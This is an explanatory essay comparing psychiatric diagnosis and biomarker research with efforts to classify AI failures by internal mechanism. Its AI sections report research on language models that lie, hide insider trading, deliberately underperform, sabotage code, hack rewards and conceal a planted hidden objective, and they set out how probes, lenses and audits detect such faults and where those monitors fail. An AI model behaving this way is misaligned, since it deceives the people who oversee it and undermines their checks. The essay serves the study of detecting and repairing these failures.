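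To test whether emergent misalignment has one cause, researchers would need to give many models the same narrow training and score each kind of misbehavior separately, with several judges and a harmless training set for comparison. They would then need to suppress the proposed persona features and see which misbehaviors disappear. If all of them faded in nearly every model, one cause would be a good description. If malice faded while deception remained, as the partial recovery of Llama-3.3-70B suggests could happen, researchers would need to split the label again.

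## Whether mechanisms can be measured well enough to classify by

Researchers could split sycophancy into five mechanisms and still be unable to tell which one produced a particular reply. To classify new cases by mechanism, they need a test that gives the same result when repeated and seldom confuses one mechanism with another. In medicine, a test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. A test needs both, since one that is positive for everyone has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero.

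### Candidate tests in psychiatry

Bruce Cuthbert, who led the development of RDoC, had more reason than most to hope for a biological test. He and the psychiatrist Anissa Abi-Dargham led the subcommittee on biology for the next DSM, which wrote *The Future of DSM* (Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues, 2026). According to Psychiatry at the Margins, the subcommittee concluded that only Alzheimer's disease has biomarkers sensitive and specific enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis. Even there, doctors dispute whether someone with amyloid but no symptoms is ill. *Candidate biomarkers in psychiatric disorders* (Abi-Dargham, Moeller and colleagues, 2023) had reported a similar lack of biomarkers three years earlier, but the two conclusions are not fully independent because Abi-Dargham contributed to both.

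Alzheimer's researchers had two abnormal proteins to measure. Psychiatric disorders have no equivalent target, according to *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, a position paper from the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology. Besides the biotypes of psychosis, the DSM subcommittee lists three promising signals:

| Signal | Finding |
|---|---|
| Polygenic risk score, which adds up thousands of small genetic risks | People in the top tenth of scores have 2.3 times the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis |
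| C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood protein that rises with inflammation | Raised in about 27% of patients with depression |
| Activity in brain circuits for cognitive control, measured by a scan | Reduced in a "cognitive biotype" of about 25% of patients with depression |

Anand Kumar, the former committee member, distinguishes biomarkers from "biological factors", which play a part in a disorder but have not yet led to a laboratory test. He told Hughes-Castleberry that the immune system plays a part in about 30% of cases of major depression, but doctors have no test to identify those cases.

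The share of depressed patients with raised C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation, depends on the cut-off. A 2019 meta-analysis by Emanuele Osimo and colleagues found levels above 3 milligrams per liter in 27% of depressed patients and above 1 milligram in 58%. The odds of a level above 3 were only about 1.5 times as high in depressed patients as in comparable people without depression, which implies that roughly 20% of the comparison group had one too.

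The subcommittee suggests using CRP to find an inflammatory subtype among people already diagnosed with depression. For that use, whether the same patients still have high levels a month later matters more than whether healthy people can have high levels too. A cold can raise CRP for days, so a single blood sample may put a patient in the wrong group.

### What 2.3 times the odds means for one person

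Grace, an imaginary healthy woman, learns that her polygenic score for schizophrenia is in the top tenth. Suppose that 1% of people develop schizophrenia. In a town of 10,000, the figures would be roughly these:

| | Schizophrenia | No schizophrenia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top tenth of scores** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| **Everyone else** | 80 | 8,920 | 9,000 |

In the top tenth, 20 people develop schizophrenia and 980 don't, while among everyone else 80 do and 8,920 don't, so the odds are about 2.3 times as high in the top tenth. Grace, who is in the top tenth, has a 2% chance of developing schizophrenia. A doctor who diagnosed everyone in that group would be wrong about 980 people and would miss 80 of the 100 who become ill. If the 2.3 instead compares the top tenth with the whole population, Grace's chance is about 2.3%, which makes no practical difference.

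A general rule gives the same answer:

odds after the test = odds before the test × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The score flags 20% of people with schizophrenia and 9.9% of people without it, so a high score roughly doubles a person's odds of having it. Grace's odds started at 1 to 99, so a test would have to multiply them by 99 to bring her to an even chance. If the test detected 80% of cases, it could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of people without schizophrenia.

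The same genetic score would be more informative in a clinic for people with a first episode of psychosis. If half of the patients turn out to have schizophrenia, doubling the odds raises a patient's chance from 50% to 67%. But the patients are at the clinic because of their symptoms, so the high starting chance depends on a symptom-based classification.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of the other patients would have bipolar disorder, which shares much of its genetic risk with schizophrenia. *Transdiagnostic Biomarkers of Psychopathology* describes many polygenic scores as measures of a broad vulnerability to mental illness. The subcommittee adds that the scores may be biased toward some populations and may add little to what doctors already learn from family history.

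### Brain maps and unsteady tasks

RDoC's designers assumed that each domain, such as reward or cognition, corresponds to measurable brain systems. Quah, Jo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, using functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They collected 84 whole-brain activity maps, made during laboratory tasks, from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. They fitted their models to 37 maps chosen to represent the domains evenly, then checked the results on the other 47 and on 36 maps built from a separate database.

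They used a *bifactor* model, which splits each map into a pattern that all the tasks share and a pattern specific to one domain:

map = *a* × general pattern + *b* × domain pattern + remainder

This model, which split up the cognitive domain, fitted the maps better than RDoC's own domains did. The general pattern is unsurprising, since almost any task in a scanner involves following instructions and paying attention. But it makes diagnosing by function harder. If a patient's brain responds weakly during a reward task, the problem may be in reward processing or in something every task needs.

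Quah and colleagues also found that the maps underrepresented the domain of arousal and regulation, which limited what they could conclude about it. Their study examined which tasks resemble one another. To classify patients, a task must also give the same person similar scores on different days.

Many tasks don't. In *The Reliability Paradox* (2018), Craig Hedge and colleagues gave volunteers seven classic tests of attention and self-control twice, three weeks apart. Reliability ranged from 0 to 0.82 and was low for most of them. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the color of the ink in which a word is printed, and are slower when the word "red" appears in blue. Almost everyone shows this effect, which is why psychologists like the task. It is also why the task is poor at telling people apart:

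reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from measurement error)

Suppose people's true delays differ with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and the error in one session has a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. Reliability is then 400 / (400 + 900), or about 0.31. A session four times as long would halve the error to 15 milliseconds and raise reliability to 0.64, assuming boredom didn't affect the participants' performance.

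Brain scans during tasks have the same problem. Maxwell Elliott and colleagues combined 90 experiments in 2020 and found an average retest reliability of about 0.40. Combined with an unreliable diagnosis, this makes a real link very hard to see. If a brain response truly correlates at 0.50 with having depression, and clinicians diagnose depression with a kappa of 0.28, researchers should expect a correlation of

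0.50 × √(0.40 × 0.28) ≈ 0.17

They would need about nine times as many participants as they would with perfect measurements. Some of psychiatry's searches for biomarkers may therefore have failed because of poor measurement, although poor measurement is also a convenient excuse for a wrong idea.

### Probes and the shortage of known lies

AI researchers have an advantage over psychiatrists in measurement because they can record all of a model's activations, and the same text produces practically the same numbers every time. But they have difficulty working out what the numbers mean.

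Probes take the fewest resources of any tool. A researcher could fit one to replies that she has labeled as honest or deceptive. She then chooses a threshold, usually by running the probe on ordinary conversations and allowing a small share of false alarms. Finally, and most importantly, she tests the probe on situations unlike those she used to build it, because it can detect some incidental difference between the two groups instead of deception.

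In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research trained probes on simple contrasts, such as a model's replies after instructions to be honest or to lie. They then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic scenarios, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

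Despite these excellent results, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probe inadequate as a defense. Grace's arithmetic helps explain why. If 1 in 10,000 of a company's million daily conversations is deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be deceptive. The probe is still useful if staff can read 10,000 conversations a day, but a flag alone isn't enough to classify a conversation as deceptive.

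Probes can also fail in unfamiliar settings. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones. The probes failed on statements containing "not". They had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, and testing them only on similar sentences would not have revealed this. The sycophancy probes that lost accuracy when moved between facts and opinions in Llama had a similar problem.

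Better training data would help, but it is hard to get for deception. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. A false reply is a lie only if the model represents the truth and aims to mislead, and an observer cannot tell from the reply whether either is true. Model A's wrong answer about grapefruit was not a lie, and Model B's might not have been one either.

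Researchers often get around this by telling a model to lie, but then the probe may detect that the model is following an instruction to lie. Biomarker researchers had a similar problem when they had to judge blood tests by how well they matched DSM diagnoses. In both fields, researchers have used behavior to label the cases meant to validate a test of an underlying mechanism.

### Features and wiring diagrams

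A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes a model's activations *h* and computes a much longer list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, from which it tries to rebuild *h*:

*f* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*)

rebuilt *h* = *Df* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make this sum small:

(error in rebuilding *h*)² + λ × (sum of the numbers in *f*)

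The second term penalizes using many features at once. With a larger λ, each activation depends on fewer features but is reconstructed less accurately. A person or another language model then reads the passages where a feature is most active and names the feature.

One test of reliability is to repeat the training from a different random start. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this in 2025 with a sparse autoencoder of about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the features turned up in both runs. The others may still be real patterns, since each run can find a different subset. But a team that trained its own autoencoder couldn't use an incident form that listed a feature by number, and could use one that listed it by name only if its own training had also found that feature.

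Attribution graphs, the diagrams that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace the answers about Michael Batkin, go further and show how features act on one another. The researchers introduce the method with the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". They proceed roughly as follows:

1. They train a replacement for part of the model, in which features do the work of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.
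2. They run the sentence through it, copying from the real model the *attention patterns* that move information between words. They add an error term wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the real ones. Nobody can interpret the error terms.
3. They calculate how strongly each feature pushes on later features and on the answer, drop the weak links, and group related features by hand.
4. They alter a group of features in the real model and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

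The diagram showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The diagram also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model reached the answer both through Texas and by a shortcut that skipped it.

Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. This fits poorly with a scheme that assigns each failure one mechanism, because a wrong answer could come from two routes at once, and repairing only one might not correct it.

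Their tool also leaves most cases unexplained. They got satisfying explanations for about a quarter of their prompts, and even those covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. If a company used the method on 1,000 incidents at the same success rate, 750 would have "unknown" in the mechanism field. The other 250 would probably be unrepresentative, since short prompts with a clear answer are easier to trace than a long conversation. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method could very well miss a computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing would be only slight evidence that a model is safe.

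### Reading activations as words

Two methods from 2026 turn activations into something people can read without labeling features one at a time. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's final layer, at the current word and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 passages of text:

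*J* = average of (change in final layer / change in *h*)

Multiplying a new activation by *J* and converting the result into words gives a list of words the model is inclined to output, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one passage.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

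The lens misses some of what happens inside a model. When the researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude said the language was French but kept writing fluent Spanish. Practiced skills seem to bypass the patterns that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues note that a misbehavior reinforced often enough might bypass them too, so they don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model. The lens also works only for concepts that are single items in the model's vocabulary, and some of the lists it produces make no sense to the researchers.

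Anthropic published invited responses from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, which is better support than most such methods have. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss important things and give many false positives.

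A *natural language autoencoder* produces whole sentences. Researchers make two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a description *z*, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild *h* from the description alone. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the quantity that they train both copies to minimize:

average of ‖*h* − reconstruction from *z*‖²

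If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from its description, the description must contain information about the activation, but it may still be false. Suppose the verbalizer describes one of Model B's activations as "a user who loves grapefruit asks about tablets, and the model knows they are unsafe". The first half might be enough to rebuild the activation fairly well even if the second half, the only part that matters for classification, were false.

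*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this weakness on 40 conversations. For each one, a model scored whether the true description of an activation fitted better than each of eight alternatives. The true description scored higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. Against fluent versions of itself with one to four false claims, it scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The descriptions are therefore very good for identifying an activation, but a poor guide to whether a particular account of it is true.

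According to *From Correlation to Cause*, more training doesn't lower the rate of false claims about the text. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the descriptions became better at predicting a model's behavior but picked up more unsupported details. Chen's alternative, which trains on the range of activations that would fit a description, slowed the growth of these errors in three families of models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method to read several layers and positions at once and reduced its false claims. They tested it on practical tasks, such as catching a model that had silently made something up, and found that long training could make some results worse.

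### Planted faults and blind audits

All these methods need cases where someone already knows the right answer. Psychiatrists rarely have such cases, but AI researchers can make them by building a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a particular fault.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a model with a *reward model*, a second program that scores its replies. The team gave a model invented documents about quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They trained it to exploit some of these quirks and then to conceal this. It also exploited quirks that the team had never rewarded, so it seemed to have learned a general goal, not just specific habits.

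Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong, without knowing how the model had been trained. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the model. The fourth team could only chat with the model, and it failed. This is the best direct evidence that looking beyond behavior helps people identify a hidden cause. But the test involved only one model and four teams, and the successful teams had the training data as well as the activations. That data included the invented documents, and a real fault is unlikely to come with documents that describe it.

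Newer tools have passed similar tests. In a model with the same kind of planted goal, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model whose training led it to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests. It showed nothing similar in an unmodified model.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Julian Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on a narrow topic leaves a strong trace, which they could detect in a model's activations even on the first few words of unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training largely removed the trace. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found that features for the quirks were active in every conversation with their version of the reward-seeking model. A fault that developed gradually over months of varied training might be active only occasionally. The teams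 in the blind audit also knew there was something to find, whereas a company checking a new model doesn't know whether there is.

Psychiatrists know this difficulty from drug studies. Ketamine can give healthy volunteers brief symptoms that resemble psychosis, and researchers know the drug caused them. These studies have suggested useful ideas about schizophrenia, but a test that detected ketamine perfectly could miss every patient with schizophrenia.

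### Where a mechanism begins and ends

Even perfect measurement would leave open where to draw a mechanism's boundaries. The philosopher Carl Craver argues in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that nature doesn't mark where one mechanism stops and the next begins. Researchers decide which parts to include by asking what contributes to the thing they want to explain, so people who want to explain different things will draw the boundaries in different places. This challenges many philosophers' hope that mechanisms will settle disputes about classification by grouping cases that the same mechanism produces.

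The reward-seeking model shows how this can happen. Asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, it answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the hidden goal contributed only weakly to the answer. Most of the contribution came from features for recipes in general, apparently because training had made mentioning chocolate a habit. Yet when the researchers suppressed the goal features, the model answered "vegetables".

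People who agree about every measurement can still classify this answer under different mechanisms, because they want to know different things. Someone who wants to know what contributed most would attribute it to a habit, someone who wants to know what would have prevented it could blame the hidden goal, and someone who wants to know how the model came to be this way would point to its training.

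Craver's argument means that anyone classifying by mechanism has to state their question first, and that two teams who disagree may be answering different questions. The choice still isn't arbitrary, because once people agree on the question, experiments can show which parts matter, as suppressing the goal features did.

### The reliability study that is missing

The DSM-5 trials tested whether two clinicians who saw the same patient separately would make the same diagnosis. No published study appears to have tested whether two investigators who examined the same AI failure separately would identify the same mechanism. A good study would first fix the question both investigators must answer, for example "What is the smallest change inside the model that would have prevented this reply?"

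The organizers would then gather several hundred incidents with the same behavioral label, such as invented citations, from several companies' models. Most should come from ordinary use, but some should be planted faults known only to the organizers. Two teams would train their own tools from scratch and separately assign each incident to a mechanism on an agreed list, or to "unknown". They would repeat the exercise with reworded prompts, because a label that changes with the wording reflects the wording more than the model. Finally, a third team would make the change that each label implies and check whether the failure stops.

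The number of incidents matters. An approximate formula for the margin of error on kappa, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √[*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / (*n*(1 − *p*ₑ)²)]

In the earlier example of sycophantic chatbots, agreement was 80% and chance would give 58%, so kappa is 0.52. The margin of error is about 0.19 with 100 incidents and 0.09 with 400. With 100 incidents, researchers could not tell whether agreement was closer to that for schizophrenia or for PTSD in the DSM-5 trials.

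The B-SNIP team showed that a second set of patients forms nearly the same three biotypes. Many individual patients could still be assigned to a different biotype on a second visit, which matters because doctors treat individual patients. To find out how many change, psychiatrists would need to test the same patients twice, at different clinics and a few weeks apart.

In both fields, researchers should report "unknown" separately when they measure agreement. If two teams using attribution graphs agreed that 750 of 1,000 incidents were unexplained, and assigned the same mechanism to only half of the other 250, they would agree on 87.5% of incidents but on a specific mechanism in only 125.

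## Whether knowing the mechanism leads to better treatment

Even if two teams agreed on the mechanism in only 125 of 1,000 incidents, their classification would still be useful if knowing the mechanism made those 125 easier to repair. RDoC's founders similarly expected that measuring functions such as reward learning would lead to better treatments. Treatment outcomes are also a fair test of both ways of classifying, because patients' improvement can be judged the same way whichever scheme their doctor used.

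### Drugs that work across diagnoses

Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most widely prescribed antidepressants, can help people with depression, panic disorder, generalized anxiety disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and PTSD. Antipsychotics treat mania as well as schizophrenia. Supporters of mechanism-based classification see this as a sign that the DSM has split shared problems into separate disorders. Opponents answer that doctors found most of these uses by trying drugs on people with a given diagnosis, and still can't fully explain why SSRIs work.

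Disorders that respond to the same drug don't necessarily share a cause. Aspirin relieves pain from both headaches and sprained ankles, which have different causes. A diagnosis can also predict which drug will work. Clomipramine and desipramine are older antidepressants that both relieve depression, but clomipramine also helps people with OCD, while desipramine does little for them. Clomipramine acts much more strongly on serotonin than desipramine does, so a doctor choosing between the two needs to know both the diagnosis and what the drugs do.

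Psychiatrists found their first drugs largely by luck. In the early 1950s, doctors who gave iproniazid to tuberculosis patients noticed that some became unusually cheerful and energetic, and researchers worked out afterward what it did in the brain. RDoC's founders wanted to start from the mechanism instead.

In *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development*, a March 2026 review for the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues found no approved treatment that had been explicitly developed on RDoC principles. This is weak evidence against RDoC, because it dates only from 2009 and a new drug often takes more than ten years to reach patients.

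Brexanolone shows that a mechanism can suggest a useful drug without changing how doctors classify patients. It is a form of allopregnanolone, a hormone that falls sharply after childbirth. Women with severe postpartum depression improved within about three days of starting the infusion, and US regulators approved it in 2019. The trials selected women by their symptoms and the timing of the illness, and did not require a low hormone level. The treatment was burdensome, and regulators withdrew the approval in 2025 after the company stopped selling it.

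### A drug chosen for its effect on reward

The drug aticaprant came closest to fulfilling RDoC's promise. It blocks the kappa opioid receptor, which, when active, can reduce the release of dopamine in the brain's reward circuits. Researchers hoped the drug would relieve *anhedonia*, the loss of pleasure that Ben, the imaginary patient with no interest in anything, would report.

NIMH tested aticaprant in a program called FAST-FAIL, which began in 2012. The program was meant to check each step between drug and recovery in small trials, and to abandon a drug at the first step that failed. Brain scans had already shown that a tolerable dose occupied nearly all of the kappa receptors. Andrew Krystal and colleagues (2020) then randomly assigned 89 people with mood or anxiety disorders, all with marked anhedonia, to eight weeks of aticaprant or a placebo.

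Their main outcome was activity in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward circuit, which a scanner recorded while participants waited for their chance to win money in a game. Activity rose more in people taking aticaprant than in those taking the placebo. The aticaprant group's scores on a pleasure questionnaire also improved more, and Magaraggia and colleagues report a hint of improvement on a reward-learning task.

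Johnson & Johnson, the drug's developer, next gave it to people whose depression had not responded well to standard antidepressants. They improved by about two to three points more on a 60-point depression scale than people on a placebo. The benefit was small, but the company went ahead with phase 3, the large trials that regulators require. The program, VENTURA, had five trials, according to Clinical Trials Arena. In March 2025 the company ended the program because of "insufficient efficacy", while reporting that the drug was safe and well tolerated (Johnson & Johnson, 2025).

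Magaraggia and colleagues think the company's return to conventional methods may partly explain the failure. The phase 3 trials recruited people with one DSM diagnosis and measured the drug's effect mainly with a general depression scale. Only one of the scale's ten items covers the inability to feel, so a drug that only restored pleasure could barely change the total score.

This explanation has limits. According to pharmaphorum's *One of J&J's blockbuster depression hopes has flamed out*, the company had presented aticaprant as an add-on for depressed patients with anhedonia, so it knew which patients the drug was for. Fierce Biotech's *J&J fails to ace Ventura, stopping phase 3 depression program* reports that navacaprant, a rival drug with the same target, had failed its own phase 3 trial that January. That trial measured anhedonia as a secondary outcome, and the drug beat the placebo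 only among women. When a trial has failed overall, a benefit in one subgroup is often due to chance.

The simpler explanation is that aticaprant reached its receptor and changed the circuit, but the change did too little for people's depression. A sluggish reward circuit might accompany anhedonia without causing much of it. FAST-FAIL was designed to catch failures at the first two steps cheaply, but only a large trial could reveal this one. The drug may still be useful, since AdisInsight lists an early trial in schizophrenia dating from March 2026.

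### What stands in the way

Magaraggia and colleagues based their review on seven expert meetings and a search of the literature, which contained too few trials for a systematic review. They describe four obstacles:

1. **Definitions.** Nobody has agreed on what makes a trial an RDoC trial, and researchers use "anhedonia" and "apathy" loosely.
2. **Patients.** No official guidance explains how to choose participants by a disturbed function.
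3. **Outcomes.** Questionnaires tested in people with depression may work differently in people with anxiety, and many laboratory tasks are still experimental.
4. **Regulation.** US and European regulators approve drugs for recognized diseases, and have never approved one for something like "anhedonia across mood and anxiety disorders".

The last rule exists because a drug that relieves depression in general will also help patients enjoy things more, and a company could then market it as a specific treatment for anhedonia. Regulators call this *pseudospecificity*. They have accepted some narrower claims, such as aripiprazole for irritability in children with autism, but only for a symptom of an established disorder. Magaraggia and colleagues advise companies to win approval within one diagnosis first and widen the claim later.

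These obstacles would make it hard for a good drug to succeed, and they are worth fixing, but we can't tell from them whether RDoC will lead researchers to good drugs.

### Choosing patients by a marker

Psychiatrists could also keep the existing drugs and use a biological measurement to decide which patients get which drug. Several teams have tested this. Teams led by Charles Raison and Roger McIntyre gave depressed patients infliximab, an arthritis drug that blocks an inflammatory protein. The companies Alto Neuroscience and Denovo Biopharma tested drugs in patients with a particular biological marker.

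| Drug | Patients | Role of the marker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infliximab (Raison, 2013) | 60 with treatment-resistant depression | The team compared patients with high and low CRP | No benefit overall; with CRP above 5, 8 of 13 responded to the drug and 3 of 9 to placebo |
| Infliximab (McIntyre, 2019) | 60 with bipolar depression | Only patients with signs of inflammation could join | No benefit overall |
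| ALTO-100 (2024) | About 300 with major depression | The main analysis covered patients with poor memory scores | No benefit in that group |
| Liafensine (2025) | About 190 with treatment-resistant depression | The main analysis covered carriers of a genetic marker | About four points better than placebo on a 60-point scale |

Supporters of an inflammatory subtype usually cite Raison's result. In patients with high CRP, 62% responded to infliximab and 33% to placebo, but with only 22 people, a gap that large could easily be chance. McIntyre's trial was a better test because it selected patients for inflammation from the start, and the drug failed. But that trial isn't decisive either, because its patients had bipolar disorder.

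Small trials are especially bad at showing that a marker should guide treatment. Researchers have to estimate the difference between the drug's benefit in patients with the marker and its benefit in patients without it. If half the patients have the marker, each benefit is estimated from only half the data. The difference then has twice the standard error of the estimated overall benefit, so detecting a difference as large as the overall benefit takes four times as many patients.

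Liafensine is the clearest success in the table, though it didn't depend on knowing a mechanism. The drug had failed in ordinary trials. Denovo searched the genomes of people from those trials for a variant that marked the patients who had done well, then ran a new trial in carriers. The main comparison involved only carriers, so it can't show that other patients would have done worse on the drug. If the result holds up, doctors could use the marker for years before anyone explained why it worked, much as they used iproniazid.

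Early data suggested that patients in one of the three biotypes of psychosis did unusually well on clozapine, a powerful antipsychotic with serious side effects. According to Magaraggia and colleagues, a trial at several centers is now testing this. A positive result would give doctors a reason to measure biotypes even if psychosis doesn't really come in three kinds.

### Vaccinating a model against a trait

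AI researchers can change a suspected mechanism directly and see the result much sooner. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, including Jack Lindsey, described an automated way to find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. They concentrated on three traits, which they called evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For sycophancy, the procedure works like this:

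1. A researcher describes the trait in a sentence or two. Another language model turns the description into five pairs of opposite instructions, such as "always agree with the user" and "tell the user the truth", and a set of questions.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. A third model scores each answer for sycophancy, and the team discards answers that don't match their instruction.
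3. The *persona vector*, *v*, is the difference between the average activations for the sycophantic answers and for the others.
4. They test *v* at each layer by steering, and keep the layer where it changes behavior most.

They first used the vectors to check training data before training on it. For each example in a data set, they compared the answer in the data with the answer the model would have given by itself:

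score = average of [(*h* for the answer in the data − *h* for the model's own answer) · *v*]

A high score for sycophancy means that the examples are more sycophantic than the model already is, so training on them should make the model more sycophantic. The scores predicted quite well how much each trait would grow. On a large collection of real conversations, they also flagged examples that a language model had missed when asked to look for bad data. In some of these, an assistant had answered a vague request without asking for the missing details. Training on these made a model hallucinate more, though someone reading them one by one might have thought them harmless.

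The second use was treatment. One method was to train the model, then subtract *v* from its activations whenever it runs. This reduced the trait but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adding the sycophancy vector during training and removing it afterward worked better.

A simplified example shows why adding flattery during training can prevent it. Suppose a model can match a set of training examples only if its activations move 5 units toward sycophancy. Training will normally adjust the parameters until they do. If the researcher adds the 5 units herself, the examples already fit, so training changes the parameters little in that direction. When she removes the 5 units, the model is about as sycophantic as it was before training, but it has still learned whatever else the examples taught. The team compared this to a vaccine.

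This method kept the traits much lower and mostly preserved the MMLU score. Steering at a single layer did not always stop a trait when the data strongly encouraged it, though steering at every layer worked better. A more important limit is that someone has to name the trait before the procedure can find its vector, so all four steps would miss a fault that nobody has described.

### Changing what the training implies

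A researcher can get a similar effect with words alone. Two teams, one led by Daniel Tan and the other by Nevan Wichers, described *inoculation prompting* in October 2025. The researcher adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan's team trained a model on examples whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. The model later answered ordinary questions in capitals but mostly in English. Because the instruction already called for Spanish, the model did not have to learn it as a general habit. The same method greatly reduced the broad misbehavior that comes from training on insecure code.

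The Anthropic team that studied cheating on coding tasks used inoculation prompting, telling its model during training that cheating was acceptable, and the model's other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers needed a theory of the cause, namely that cheating against instructions changes the character the model learns to play, but they did not need to read any activations. The result is therefore evidence that knowing a mechanism in training can help, even when nobody can locate it in the network.

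Repairing a misaligned model can also take less theory. The OpenAI researchers who found the "toxic persona" feature took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 30 training steps and 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers fell to zero. An engineer who knew nothing about personas might well have tried the same thing first. Suppressing the feature also improved the model, so either remedy can be used, but retraining is easier because it doesn't require examining the model's internals.

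### Repairs that needed no diagnosis

When GPT-4o began flattering people in April 2025, OpenAI restored an older version within days, before it had explained what went wrong. Software companies routinely undo changes this way, which doctors can't do with patients. Jeong complains that developers rarely connect their fixes to any systematic diagnosis, but he describes his own scheme for matching treatments to diagnoses as "entirely theoretical".

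The largest test of AI repairs so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). It had teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on several tests, and tried again. They worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability did not count.

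The measure was the share of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception, 79% for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), 40% for hallucination and 26% for sycophancy. For the other five failures, they closed between 39% and 67%. For all ten, the best method also beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen.

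If mechanisms were essential to good repairs, the winning methods should have used them. About 24% of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed involved steering or editing activations. Of the winning methods for deception and sycophancy, only one did.

The deception problem was that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia but will go along with a passage that says it is Sydney. The winning method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. It trained the model to confirm the true statement and correct the false one, using the answers the model gave without pressure as examples. The agent changed only the parts of the network that move information between words, because earlier research suggested that the other parts store facts. Nobody read the model's activations, so the method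 relied on general knowledge of how models work rather than a diagnosis of this one.

The winning method for sycophancy did use activations. The agent made a copy of the model, steered the copy's activations away from the sycophantic direction, and trained the original to match the copy's answers. According to Anthropic, this gave cleaner training examples than asking the model not to flatter.

Chen and colleagues also reran the sycophancy task with some of the tools forbidden. This is the nearest thing to a comparison between repairs with and without access to internals:

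| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning on any data they could make | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the third row, which doesn't involve steering. Steering probably accounts for part of the remaining 8 points, but the last row also allowed several other techniques that the third forbade. Each row is a single run on one small model. In a related set of runs, results varied more between repeats of the same setup than between different setups, so the 8 points could be noise.

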